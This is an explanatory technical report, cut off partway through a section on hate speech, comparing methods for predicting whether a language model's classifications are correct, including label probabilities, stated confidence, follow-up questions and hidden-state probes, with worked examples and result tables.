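# Predicting whether a language model's classifications are correct, from its internal states or from its outputs alone

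## What it means to predict whether a classification is correct

Correctness prediction is the task of estimating the chance that a language model's answer to a particular input is right. It matters most where models sort text in bulk. A platform may ask a model whether each of a million comments is hateful, or a bank may ask whether each incoming message is phishing. Some of the answers are wrong, and nobody checks them one by one. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested thirty models on 78,362 questions of this general kind. The most accurate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, chose the right option 81.1% of the time. An operator who knew which answers were likely to be wrong could send those cases to a person and accept the rest.

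A second, much smaller predictor can try to judge whether a classification is correct. It may use the model's internal states, which are the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer. Or it may use only the model's outputs, which are the answer, the probabilities that go with it, and the replies to further questions. Using internal states requires access that most users of commercial models lack, and it does not always give better predictions.

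### From a prompt to a label

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text $x$, it computes a raw score, or logit, $z_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P(t \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_t)}{\sum_v \exp(z_v)}$$

To classify text with a language model, one writes a prompt that contains the text, the question and the permitted labels, and ends where the answer should begin, so that the next token is the label. Chen and colleagues do this with open models, whose weights anyone can download. They give each option a short label, such as A, B, yes or no, run the model once, and take the label with the highest probability at that position as the answer. If a model has to reason in writing first, the probabilities come from the start of its final answer. Closed models,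 which users can reach only through a company's API, get the same request as text and write a number for each option. A newer kind of service returns the option probabilities directly, without writing them as text.

Write $A$ for the model's answer and $Y$ for the reference label, the one that counts as right. Correctness is then

$$C = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } A = Y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

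and a correctness predictor estimates $P(C = 1)$ from whatever evidence it has. $C$ belongs to a text and a model together: the same comment can have $C = 1$ for one model and $C = 0$ for another. It also differs from $Y$. A detector of hateful text estimates $Y$, and becomes a correctness predictor only when someone compares its verdict with $A$. The definition takes $Y$ for granted, which is a strong assumption for hate speech, where annotators often disagree about the label.

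### What the predictor may see

At the lowest level of access, a user can only send prompts and read the text of the replies. According to Hsiao (2026), *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Claude models have never returned token probabilities, and Google's Gemini stopped doing so with version 3.1 Pro.

At the next level of access, the provider also reports probabilities for the most likely next tokens, usually as natural logarithms, or logprobs. A logprob of −0.105 means a probability of $e^{-0.105}$, about 0.90. When *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) appeared, OpenAI and DeepSeek reported logprobs for the top 20 tokens. The rest of the distribution is hidden, so estimates of its entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, tend to be slightly too low.

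Next comes the full next-token distribution, with one probability for every token in the vocabulary. In practice this usually means running the model oneself.

The deepest level is the hidden states, which are the vectors of numbers a language model computes for each token at each layer. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, a comment of 100 tokens produces about 13 million numbers, whereas the label probability is a single number.

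The information at each level of access determines the information at the shallower ones. A fixed calculation turns the last layer's hidden state at the final token into the full distribution, the reported probabilities are part of that distribution, and the answer is the permitted label with the highest probability. So on a single run, the hidden states contain at least as much information about correctness as the probabilities do. A predictor that uses the hidden states can still do worse, because it has to find a useful pattern among thousands of numbers using limited examples. A user with shallow access can also ask another question, which makes the model compute something that was not in the first run.

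Researchers usually call methods that need little access to the model "black-box" and methods that need more "white-box", but they disagree on what to call methods that use token probabilities. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) counts a method as white-box if it needs logits or internal states, and as black-box if it uses only generated text. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) also counts token probabilities as white-box. So does the software package *UQLM* (2025), whose "white-box" methods need only the token probabilities from an API. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (Sam, Finzi and Kolter, 2025) describes its method as "completely black-box", although it uses the top few token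 probabilities, and reserves "white-box" for access to the full distribution and the hidden states. *GENUINE* (2025) puts token probabilities in a middle category, "grey-box", a term that *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) also uses.

A finding that black-box methods beat white-box ones can mean that token probabilities beat hidden states or that plain text beat token probabilities, depending on which group the probabilities are placed in. This report therefore uses *output-only signal* for any evidence from the model's text or the token probabilities it reports, and *internal signal* for any evidence from hidden states or other computations inside the model. It refers to the full distribution by name because it doesn't fit clearly into either category.

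### The basic signals

**Label probability** is the cheapest. If a label consists of several tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, its raw probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

$$c(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Some of the model's probability always leaks to tokens that are not labels, such as the "The" of a full sentence. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, therefore divide by the total over the set $\mathcal{Y}$ of permitted labels:

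$$\hat{c}(y \mid x) = \frac{c(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} c(y' \mid x)}$$

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.54, "no" 0.06, and everything else 0.40. The raw probability of its answer, "yes", is 0.54, and the label probability is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 0.90. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, this correction improved the separation of right from wrong answers by as much as 33% on classification tasks.

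With two single-token labels the formula simplifies. If the answer is "yes", dividing top and bottom by $\exp(z_{\text{yes}})$ gives

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}))}$$

The difference $z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}$ is the logit margin. The probability of the chosen label increases with the margin's absolute value, so ranking texts by either one gives the same order. The margin also equals the difference between the two logprobs, so an API user can often compute it without access to hidden states.

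**Stated confidence** is a figure the model writes when asked, such as "Confidence: 85%". It needs only text access. The number may reflect a learned way of talking more than the chance of being right, which Wang and Zhang name as the method's main weakness. But the method has improved. Hsiao studied models as judges of other models' writing and found that, on OpenAI's GPT-5 generation, a well-designed request for stated confidence worked better on subjective criteria than a score computed from logprobs, although the standard advice is to prefer logprobs. The request warned the model that it had been overconfident before and told it to argue both sides first.

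**Agreement across repeated samples** is how often the model gives the same answer when the user asks the same question $k$ times, each time drawing the answer at random according to the model's probabilities instead of taking the most likely token. For a one-token label, this is a slow way to estimate the label probability. With a true value of 0.90 and ten samples, the estimate is typically off by about 0.09. It is still the natural substitute when an API doesn't return probabilities. Sam and colleagues prove that a predictor trained on such estimates approaches the one trained on true probabilities, provided that the number of samples per question grows with the number of training examples. When the model reasons before it answers, agreement is a separate signal from the label probability, because each sample generates new reasoning.

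**The probability that its own answer is true**, or P(True), comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They show the model the question together with its proposed answer, ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and read the probability of (A). Xie and colleagues use a Yes/No version and normalise it in the same way as a label probability:

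$$\hat{c}_s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

The method suits free-form answers, where the probability of an exact wording is weak evidence of correctness. For a yes/no classification, it nearly repeats the original question, except that the prompt now includes the model's first answer. One can also ask many follow-up questions other than "is this correct?", and a family of predictors uses the model's replies to them.

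A **probe** is a small classifier, most often a logistic regression, that someone trains on hidden states. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Run the language model on a few hundred to tens of thousands of texts with reference labels, and record each answer $A$.
2. At a chosen layer and token, often the last token of the prompt, save the hidden state $h$.
3. Set $C = 1$ where $A = Y$ and $C = 0$ elsewhere.
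4. Fit a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ comes as close as possible to $C$. Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the fit minimises the average of $-[C \log p + (1 - C)\log(1 - p)]$, usually plus a penalty on large weights.
5. Pick the layer and the strength of the penalty on a second set of texts, and measure performance on a third.

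Fitting a probe does not change the language model. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026) uses probes of this kind on the final layer as a baseline for its own method. It fits them with 30,000 training examples from each of three question-answering datasets and a penalty that pushes most of the probe's weights to zero.

Training a probe requires answers already marked right or wrong, while the other four signals work without them. This extra information alone can give the probe an advantage. A fair comparison therefore includes a small classifier trained on the same marked answers but using only the model's outputs.

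### Measuring a predictor, on ten texts

In this invented example, a model has labelled ten comments, six of them correctly. The table lists the comments from highest to lowest label probability.

| Text | Model's answer $A$ | Reference label $Y$ | Label probability | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not hateful | not hateful | 0.99 | 1 |
| 2 | hateful | hateful | 0.98 | 1 |
| 3 | not hateful | not hateful | 0.97 | 1 |
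| 4 | not hateful | not hateful | 0.95 | 1 |
| 5 | hateful | hateful | 0.93 | 1 |
| 6 | hateful | not hateful | 0.90 | 0 |
| 7 | not hateful | not hateful | 0.88 | 1 |
| 8 | not hateful | hateful | 0.84 | 0 |
| 9 | hateful | not hateful | 0.80 | 0 |
| 10 | not hateful | hateful | 0.76 | 0 |

**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The correct answer scores higher in 23 of them, and the exception is text 7, which scores below text 6. The AUROC is therefore 23/24, or about 0.96.

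This AUROC is easy to confuse with the one that papers on hate speech detection usually report, which measures how often a hateful text gets a higher probability of being *hateful* than a harmless one does. On the same ten texts, that figure is 20/24, or 0.83. Accuracy is a poor substitute for either. If a model is right 95% of the time, a predictor that calls every answer correct is 95% accurate but finds no errors, and its AUROC is 0.5.

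**Expected calibration error** (ECE) measures whether the numbers mean what they appear to mean. If a score is well calibrated, answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. To compute ECE, sort the $N$ answers into bins $B_b$ by score, take the gap between the average score and the actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_b) - \text{conf}(B_b)\bigr|$$

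Ten bins are customary, but two bins of five are enough for ten texts. Texts 1 to 5 have an average score of 0.964 and an accuracy of 1, a gap of 0.036. Texts 6 to 10 have an average score of 0.836, but only one of the five is right, so the accuracy is 0.2 and the gap is 0.636. The ECE is (0.036 + 0.636) / 2, or 0.336, which is very bad. The average score across all ten texts is 0.90, so someone who took the scores at face value would expect one error, but there are four.

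The same scores rank the answers almost perfectly but badly misstate how reliable they are. This is possible because AUROC depends only on their order. Replacing each score $s$ with $1 - 4(1 - s)$ turns 0.99 into 0.96 and 0.76 into 0.04. The order doesn't change, so the AUROC stays at 0.96, but the ECE falls to 0.144 and the average score falls to 0.60, exactly the model's accuracy. (The factor of four was chosen using the correct answers. In practice, one fits such a correction on separate labelled texts.) The Brier score, the average squared difference between score and $C$, depends on both ranking and calibration. It falls from 0.276, which is worse than the 0.25 from scoring every answer 0.5, to 0.090.

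Real models can also have similar AUROCs but very different calibration. Xie and colleagues tested label probability on multiple-choice questions from the CommonsenseQA benchmark. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 had an AUROC of 0.80 and an ECE of 0.196, while the 9-billion-parameter GLM-4 had an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.025. They attribute the poor calibration to reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards good answers and tends to push probabilities towards zero or one. Kadavath and colleagues found that dividing the logits of a model trained this way by 2.5 largely repaired its calibration on three evaluations. With two labels, such a division cannot change how label probability ranks the classifications.

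**The trade-off between coverage and error** is closest to what an operator needs. In selective classification the model decides only the cases that score above a threshold $\tau$, and the others go elsewhere, typically to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the model keeps, and selective error is the share of those that it gets wrong:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = P(s \geq \tau), \qquad \text{error}(\tau) = P(C = 0 \mid s \geq \tau)$$

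On the ten texts:

| Threshold | Texts the model keeps | Coverage | Errors among them | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1–10 | 100% | 4 | 40% |
| 0.82 | 1–8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.86 | 1–7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 0.92 | 1–5 | 50% | 0 | 0% |

The ranking of the scores alone determines which combinations of coverage and error are available. Calibration matters when the operator chooses among them without marked examples. If the scores were calibrated, a threshold of 0.75 would keep errors to at most 25% of the accepted classifications, but here 40% are wrong. Agnimo and colleagues summarize the whole curve by the share of the possible improvement over random rejection that a score achieves. The scores here achieve 94%, averaged over the ten possible cut-offs.

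None of these measures distinguishes a harmless comment that the model flags (texts 6 and 9) from a hateful one that it misses (texts 8 and 10). $C$ is 0 in both cases, though the two errors harm different people.

### The first experiments

Early work on both kinds of signal appeared in 2022 and 2023. Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' label probabilities matched their accuracy well, although replacing one option with "none of the above" made the match worse. P(True), however, stayed around 50% when the prompt had no worked examples. It improved when the prompt included examples and, for short answers, several of the model's own alternative attempts. With that help, the 52-billion-parameter model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than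 its answers overall.

In the same paper, the researchers also trained an internal predictor by adding an output to the model, named P(IK) for "I know", to estimate from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. They sampled thirty answers to each trivia question and trained the whole model, including the new output, to predict the proportion that were correct. The AUROC was 0.864 on unseen trivia questions. On a story-completion test, it was 0.606 for the version trained only on trivia and 0.853 for one whose training had included that kind of task. Predictors that perform well on the kinds of task they were trained on but poorly on others have been a recurring problem since.

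Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a separate classifier on a language model's hidden states without changing the model. The classifier predicts whether a statement is true, which is $Y$. This is the same as predicting whether the model is correct only when the model wrote the statement itself. They collected 6,084 sentences, half of them true, on six topics including cities and chemical elements, and fed them to two open models. They then trained a small neural network on five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71% for one model and 83% for the other. Asking the weaker model directly, with a few examples in the prompt, gave about 54%, as did training the same classifier on sentence vectors from BERT, an older language model.

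The classifier was less accurate on a more important test, 245 sentences that the first model had written itself. It reached 64% at best, or 71% after the researchers adjusted its threshold on some of those sentences. GPT-4, which saw only the text, judged 84% of them correctly. The words "knows" and "lying" also overstate the result. The experiment established that some pattern in the hidden states separates true sentences from false ones better than chance, on topics outside the training set. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) later tested the same kind of classifier on altered versions of statements and concluded, in its subtitle, that "Truthfulness Representations Rely on Superficial Resemblance".

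## Follow-up questions compared with hidden states on seven tasks

Azaria and Mitchell's main test compared hidden states with little more than one direct question to the same model. Sam and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) compared them with a stronger output-only method, QueRE (Follow-up Question Representation Elicitation). After the model answers, QueRE asks it roughly fifty yes/no questions, and a linear predictor estimates from the replies whether the answer was right. Sam and colleagues emphasize in their abstract that QueRE "can even outperform" predictors that use internal signals. In the detailed results, it has a large advantage on questions answered in free text, but not on classification.

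### From replies to a prediction

Write $x$ for the original question, $a$ for the model's most likely answer and $q_1, \dots, q_d$ for the follow-up questions. For each follow-up, the user sends the question, the answer and the follow-up as one prompt and reads the probability of "yes", rescaled so that "yes" and "no" sum to one:

$$z_j = P(\text{yes} \mid x \oplus a \oplus q_j)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ denotes joining pieces of text. Each follow-up question has its own prompt, which excludes the model's replies to the others, so all fifty can run in parallel. The feature vector is $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$.

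Sam and colleagues wrote nine of the questions, including "Would you change your answer?" and "Are you able to explain your answer?". GPT-4 generated the other forty, most of which have no bearing on the answer, such as "Do you require an internet connection to function?" and "Are you capable of generating poetry?".

The vector also includes two confidence scores. Pre-confidence is the probability of "yes" to "Will you answer this question correctly?", asked before the model answers. Post-confidence is the probability of "yes" to "Do you think your answer is correct?", asked afterwards, and is a version of P(True). On closed-ended tasks, where the model picks from fixed options, the vector also contains the probability of each option. With two options, the vector has 53 numbers, compared with 4,096 in one hidden state of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

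The predictor is a logistic regression, $p = \sigma(\beta \cdot z + b)$, like a probe but with $z$ in place of the hidden state. Sam and colleagues trained it on up to 5,000 marked answers, or 1,000 for the largest models, and tested it on 1,000 others. They trained the same kind of regression on the hidden state at the last token (a baseline they call RepE) and on the full next-token distribution. They ran all three on Meta's Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They also ran QueRE on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, whose hidden states are not available. All five models are now several generations old.

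If an API doesn't return token probabilities, the user can ask each follow-up $k$ times and use the share of "yes" replies as $z_j$. With $n$ training examples, the error in the fitted weights shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n} + \sqrt{n}/k$, so $k$ has to grow faster than $\sqrt{n}$ for the error to approach zero. In a test with GPT-3.5 and 5 to 25 samples per question, sampling lowered AUROC by less than two points. But QueRE scored below 0.6 on that task even with the true probabilities, so its score had little room to fall. Asking fifty questions ten times each also takes 500 replies per classification.

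### Free-text answers: QueRE beats hidden states in all six comparisons

Two of the seven tasks, Natural Questions and SQuAD, are open-ended. Natural Questions contains factual questions that people typed into Google, and SQuAD contains questions about a given paragraph. The table shows the AUROC for predicting whether each answer was correct.

| Task | Model | Hidden states | Full distribution | Post-confidence alone | QueRE |
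|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3B | 0.664 | 0.593 | 0.819 | 0.960 |
| | 8B | 0.652 | 0.563 | 0.850 | 0.948 |
| | 70B | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.798 | 0.953 |
| SQuAD | 3B | 0.703 | 0.689 | 0.922 | 0.958 |
| | 8B | 0.699 | 0.684 | 0.793 | 0.949 |
| | 70B | 0.707 | 0.698 | 0.782 | 0.894 |

QueRE beats hidden states by between 0.19 and 0.30. Post-confidence, a single number from one reply, needs no training and also beats them in all six rows. It would be odd for a probe trained on thousands of hidden-state values to do worse than that one number unless the probe was missing something important.

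The hidden states may lack information about the model's answer. For the Llama models on these two tasks, post-confidence has an AUROC 0.24 to 0.41 higher than pre-confidence, and the main difference is that post-confidence is measured with the answer in the model's context. Sam and colleagues take the hidden state "at the last token position" but don't specify whether the answer comes before that token. If the text ended with the question, the probe had to predict whether an answer the model hadn't yet written would be correct. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) found that the choice of token matters, and that the hidden states of the generated answer token work better than an average over the question and the answer.

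When a classification answer is a single label, however, the hidden state at the end of the prompt already determines the probability of every label. For the Llama models on the four closed-ended tasks discussed below, showing the model the answer changes the AUROC of the confidence question by only −0.05 to +0.04. With these models, follow-up questions therefore lose most of the advantage they may have had from coming after a finished answer. For GPT-4o-mini, showing the answer adds 0.12 on CommonsenseQA.

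The way the answers were marked may also have helped QueRE. SQuAD answers counted as correct only if they matched the reference exactly, so a full sentence containing the right name was marked wrong. A model that rereads its answer can respond to such differences in form, which have little to do with knowledge. This could be one reason why QueRE scores much higher for Llama than for the GPT models, where its AUROC is between 0.68 and 0.71 on the same two tasks. In three of those four GPT comparisons, QueRE did worse than an untrained signal, either agreement across ten samples or semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups.

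The first version of the paper, *Predicting the Performance of Black-Box LLMs through Self-Queries* (Sam, Finzi and Kolter, 2025), also tested the answer's log-probability alone as a predictor. On Natural Questions it scored 0.907, 0.792 and 0.833 for the three Llama models, well above the scores from hidden states. That version lists the log-probability among QueRE's features for open-ended tasks. The published version doesn't, yet its QueRE scores for Llama are the same to four decimal places. Some of QueRE's success on Natural Questions therefore probably comes from the log-probability rather than the follow-up questions.

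QueRE did better on two reasoning benchmarks, which Sam and colleagues tried only with the GPT models. Its AUROC was 0.77 and 0.73 on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 0.68 and 0.79 on programming problems from Code Contests. It beat every other output-only signal in all four cases, although semantic entropy came close in one, with an AUROC of 0.75.

### Fixed options: an even split

The closed-ended tasks are closer to what a moderation system or a phishing filter does. BoolQ has true-or-false questions about a passage, and CommonsenseQA has everyday questions with five answer options. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two words fits a gap in a sentence. In HaluEval, it judges whether a chatbot's reply contains made-up information.

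| Task | Model | Hidden states | Full distribution | Label probability | QueRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 3B | 0.703 | 0.699 | 0.652 | 0.701 |
| | 8B | 0.786 | 0.781 | 0.686 | 0.840 |
| | 70B | 0.865 | 0.857 | 0.740 | 0.901 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3B | 0.836 | 0.842 | 0.577 | 0.725 |
| | 8B | 0.891 | 0.888 | 0.586 | 0.833 |
| | 70B | 0.948 | 0.942 | 0.591 | 0.964 |
| WinoGrande | 3B | 0.541 | 0.540 | 0.500 | 0.536 |
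| | 8B | 0.593 | 0.596 | 0.511 | 0.533 |
| | 70B | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.509 | 0.545 |
| HaluEval | 3B | 0.667 | 0.675 | 0.751 | 0.750 |
| | 8B | 0.605 | 0.619 | 0.634 | 0.678 |
| | 70B | 0.597 | 0.603 | 0.532 | 0.600 |

Hidden states beat QueRE in six of these twelve rows: one on BoolQ, two on CommonsenseQA and all three on WinoGrande. They also beat QueRE in all three rows of a fifth closed-ended task, hate speech, by margins that need a separate explanation. Across the five tasks, hidden states and the full distribution each beat QueRE in nine of fifteen rows.

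Counting wins exaggerates some tiny differences. With 1,000 test questions, chance alone typically moves an AUROC of 0.7 by nearly 0.02. If only gaps above 0.03 count, hidden states do better in three of the twelve rows, QueRE does better in four, and five are ties. So the abstract's emphasis on the success of output-only methods reflects the free-text tasks. In the body of the paper, Sam and colleagues claim only that, for classification, QueRE is most often the best of the *black-box* methods.

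QueRE's best classification result is on BoolQ. With the 8B model, 45% of the answers that QueRE flagged were wrong, and the reported scores imply that it caught about 79% of all errors. For label probability, 27% of the flagged answers were wrong, and it caught about 39% of all errors. If an operator sent the answers QueRE flagged to a human reviewer, more than half of them would still be correct.

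The trained predictor's probabilities are also only moderately reliable. On BoolQ, the expected calibration error fell from 0.296 with label probability to 0.189 with QueRE for the 8B model, and from 0.284 to 0.150 for the 70B model. It probably didn't fall further because Sam and colleagues weight right and wrong answers equally in training, which pushes the predictor towards the probabilities that would hold if half of all answers were wrong. An operator could sensibly recalibrate the predictor on a separate sample with the real proportion of errors.

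On WinoGrande, no method scores above 0.60 with any of the Llama models. Hidden states score highest in all three rows, but all the scores are too low for a useful review queue.

Hidden states seem to outperform follow-up questions most clearly on CommonsenseQA, a task the models did badly on. If a signal ranks answers at random, the share of flagged answers that are wrong will be about the same as the share of all answers that are wrong. For the 8B model, pre-confidence is nearly random (AUROC 0.51), and 80% of the answers it flags are wrong. So roughly 80% of all the model's answers must have been wrong, which is what guessing among five options would produce. The 70B model appears to have done little better. The same reasoning suggests that the 8B model got about 70% of HaluEval wrong, although that task has only two options.

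When a model performs this badly, its label probability is unlikely to be informative. A trained predictor can still succeed by identifying the right option and comparing it with the model's choice. Xie and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.83 for label probability on CommonsenseQA with two other models, far above the 0.58 to 0.59 here. The high scores for hidden states on this task are therefore weak evidence of how well they would work for a classifier that is usually right.

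On HaluEval, QueRE outperforms hidden states in all three rows, but the follow-up questions may contribute little to that lead. For the 3B model, label probability alone does just as well. For the 8B model, the whole vector reaches 0.68, while the follow-up questions without the extra features reach only about 0.58 in Sam and colleagues' learning curves.

### Moving a trained predictor elsewhere

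An operator's texts change over time, so a predictor that works only on the data it was trained on has limited use. Sam and colleagues trained predictors on one open-ended task and tested them on the other, using the 70B model. They also trained predictors on one size of Llama and tested them on the next, using SQuAD.

| Trained on → tested on | Hidden states | Post-confidence | QueRE | QueRE trained on the test setting |
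|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD → Natural Questions | 0.490 | 0.798 | 0.896 | 0.953 |
| Natural Questions → SQuAD | 0.497 | 0.782 | 0.793 | 0.894 |
| 3B → 8B | not possible | 0.793 | 0.841 | 0.949 |
| 8B → 70B | not possible | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.894 |

The probes on hidden states fall to chance when the dataset changes, and they can't transfer between model sizes because the vectors have different lengths. QueRE keeps much of its performance, but its lead over post-confidence, which needs no training, shrinks to between 0.01 and 0.10. When the predictor is transferred from Natural Questions to SQuAD, using fifty questions adds about 0.01 over asking the single question "Do you think your answer is correct?"

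Another of the paper's experiments helps explain the loss between model sizes. A linear predictor using the same features could distinguish GPT-4o-mini from three other models with an AUROC of 0.998. Each model's replies to follow-up questions evidently have their own pattern, so weights fitted to one model will be somewhat wrong for another. All the transfer tests use open-ended tasks, so they don't establish how well QueRE transfers between classification tasks.

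Using few features also allows a stronger mathematical guarantee of accuracy. For the 8B model on SQuAD, accuracy on new, balanced data is, with 99% confidence, at least 81% for the QueRE predictor and 57% for hidden states. For BoolQ, Sam and colleagues report lower bounds in the first version of their paper of 67% for QueRE and 55% for hidden states with the 8B model, but 52% and 56% with the 70B model. These guarantees apply to new data of the same kind, not to a different dataset.

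### How many questions, and does their content matter?

Asking more follow-up questions improves the predictions, with diminishing returns. On SQuAD with the 8B model, five to ten questions give an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90 and take 0.17 seconds per example, while all fifty give 0.949 and take 0.89 seconds. Semantic entropy takes 2.44 seconds and reaches 0.521. The same comparison lists post-confidence at 0.515, but this appears to be a mistake, because the main results give that figure for pre-confidence and 0.793 for post-confidence. If 0.793 is correct, a single question, which takes about a tenth of a second, predicts much better than the comparison suggests.

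Sam and colleagues also replaced the follow-up questions with unrelated sentences, such as one about winds whispering through an ancient forest, and recorded the probability of "yes" after each one. The unrelated sentences also predicted correctness, though usually less well than the real questions. In the first version of their paper, Sam and colleagues report that the unrelated sentences sometimes did better. Asking GPT-4 for a more diverse set of questions did not consistently improve the predictions.

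These results are evidence against interpreting QueRE's replies as the model's reports about its own answer. Each prompt makes the model process the question and answer again, and the probability of "yes" summarizes the resulting hidden state as one number. With fifty prompts, the regression gets fifty such numbers and finds the combination that best predicts whether the answer is correct, so even a question about poetry can contribute. Sam and colleagues also treat the replies as abstract inputs, not as explanations.

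### Training on marked answers is a separate advantage

QueRE, like a probe, learns from answers marked right or wrong, while pre-confidence, post-confidence and semantic entropy use no marked answers. On Code Contests, GPT-3.5's post-confidence has an AUROC of 0.42, so its wrong answers tend to get higher scores than its right ones. A predictor trained on marked answers could have reversed that order. When QueRE beats one of these untrained signals, some of the gap comes from training on marked answers and some from the extra replies.

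A side experiment on BoolQ provides a partial check. Sam and colleagues replaced the linear predictor with a small neural network. With the 8B model, the network reached 0.836 when trained only on the log-probabilities of the answers, compared with 0.686 for label probability in the main results. A network trained on all of QueRE's features reached 0.869. The gap between label probability and QueRE shrinks from 0.154 to 0.033 when both use a trained network. With the 70B model, it shrinks from 0.161 to 0.089.

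The type of predictor may matter here as well as the training. If the inputs are the probabilities of "true" and "false", a linear predictor can learn to give more weight to one label than the other, but it takes a nonlinear predictor, such as a network, to learn to give more weight to whichever label is more probable. The experiment is rough, since several of the networks on other tasks scored exactly 0.5 and had evidently failed to train.

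The GPT models provide another control. Their APIs return probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, so the "full distribution" predictor is also an output-only method here, trained on the same marked answers as QueRE but without the follow-up questions. Across the two GPT models and the four closed-ended tasks in the table above, it beats QueRE in five of eight comparisons, though its average AUROC is slightly lower (0.660, against 0.669 for QueRE). On classification with these models, fifty follow-up questions therefore add very little on average to a trained predictor that uses the probabilities from the original answer.

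In *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of supervision from the effect of access to hidden states more directly. They trained two random forests on the same marked answers, one given features of the token probabilities and the other given hidden states as well. The task was MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The first column of numbers gives the result for the better of two untrained signals, the probability of the chosen option and the entropy over the four options.

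| Model | Best untrained probability signal | Trained on probability features | Trained with hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.742 | 0.776 | 0.833 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.698 | 0.698 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.830 |

The second column of numbers adds supervision from marked answers, and the third also adds access to hidden states. Supervision alone adds 0.034 for Gemma and almost nothing for the two Llama models. Hidden states then add between 0.02 and 0.06. Comparing only the first and third columns for Gemma would attribute the whole gain of 0.091 to hidden states, although more than a third of it came from the marked answers. Liu and colleagues didn't include follow-up questions, so their experiment can't show whether QueRE would have closed the remaining gap.

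Supervision can also help when only the model's outputs are available. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, note that an operator needs a marked dataset anyway, to check a confidence score before relying on it. They use part of that dataset to train a simple classifier that takes existing output-only scores as inputs. Another part serves as a record of past questions. For each new question, the classifier also receives the similarity of the closest past questions and whether the model answered them correctly. They report that this consistently improves on the original scores across datasets and models, though the best type of classifier varies by task.

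*Pinocchio* (2026) presents a separate model that predicts correctness from text alone, without token probabilities. It was trained on graded responses from many language models. Its AUROC is 0.862 on unseen responses and averages 0.814 on thirteen models not in its training data. These figures come from different tasks than QueRE's and aren't comparable with them, but they show that a trained model can predict correctness well from text without repeatedly questioning the original model.

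Hidden states were also at a disadvantage in the QueRE experiments. Sam and colleagues trained every logistic regression with the default settings of a standard software package, which suit 53 features better than thousands, and they report no search for the best layer or penalty. The problem is worst for the 70B model, whose hidden states have 8,192 numbers each, because the probe was trained on only 1,000 marked answers. With eight times as many weights as examples, such a probe can fit its training answers perfectly and still do poorly on new ones. QueRE beat hidden states on BoolQ and CommonsenseQA with that model, but it might not have done so against a better-tuned probe or with a larger training set.

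## Why hidden states scored almost perfectly on hate speech

The fifth closed-ended task, hate speech detection, gave hidden states their largest lead over QueRE. The model reads a short text and decides whether it is hateful. Sam and colleagues call the task DHate and report these AUROCs:

| Model | Hidden states | Full distribution | QueRE | Post-confidence | Label probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
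| Llama 3 3B | 0.961 | 0.936 | 0.799 | 0.525 | 0.432 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.978 | 0.973 | 0.858 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.790 | 0.446 | 0.365 |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 0.735 (top five tokens) | 0.744 | 0.537 | 0.520 |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 0.707 (top five tokens) | 0.748 | 0.706 | 0.455 |

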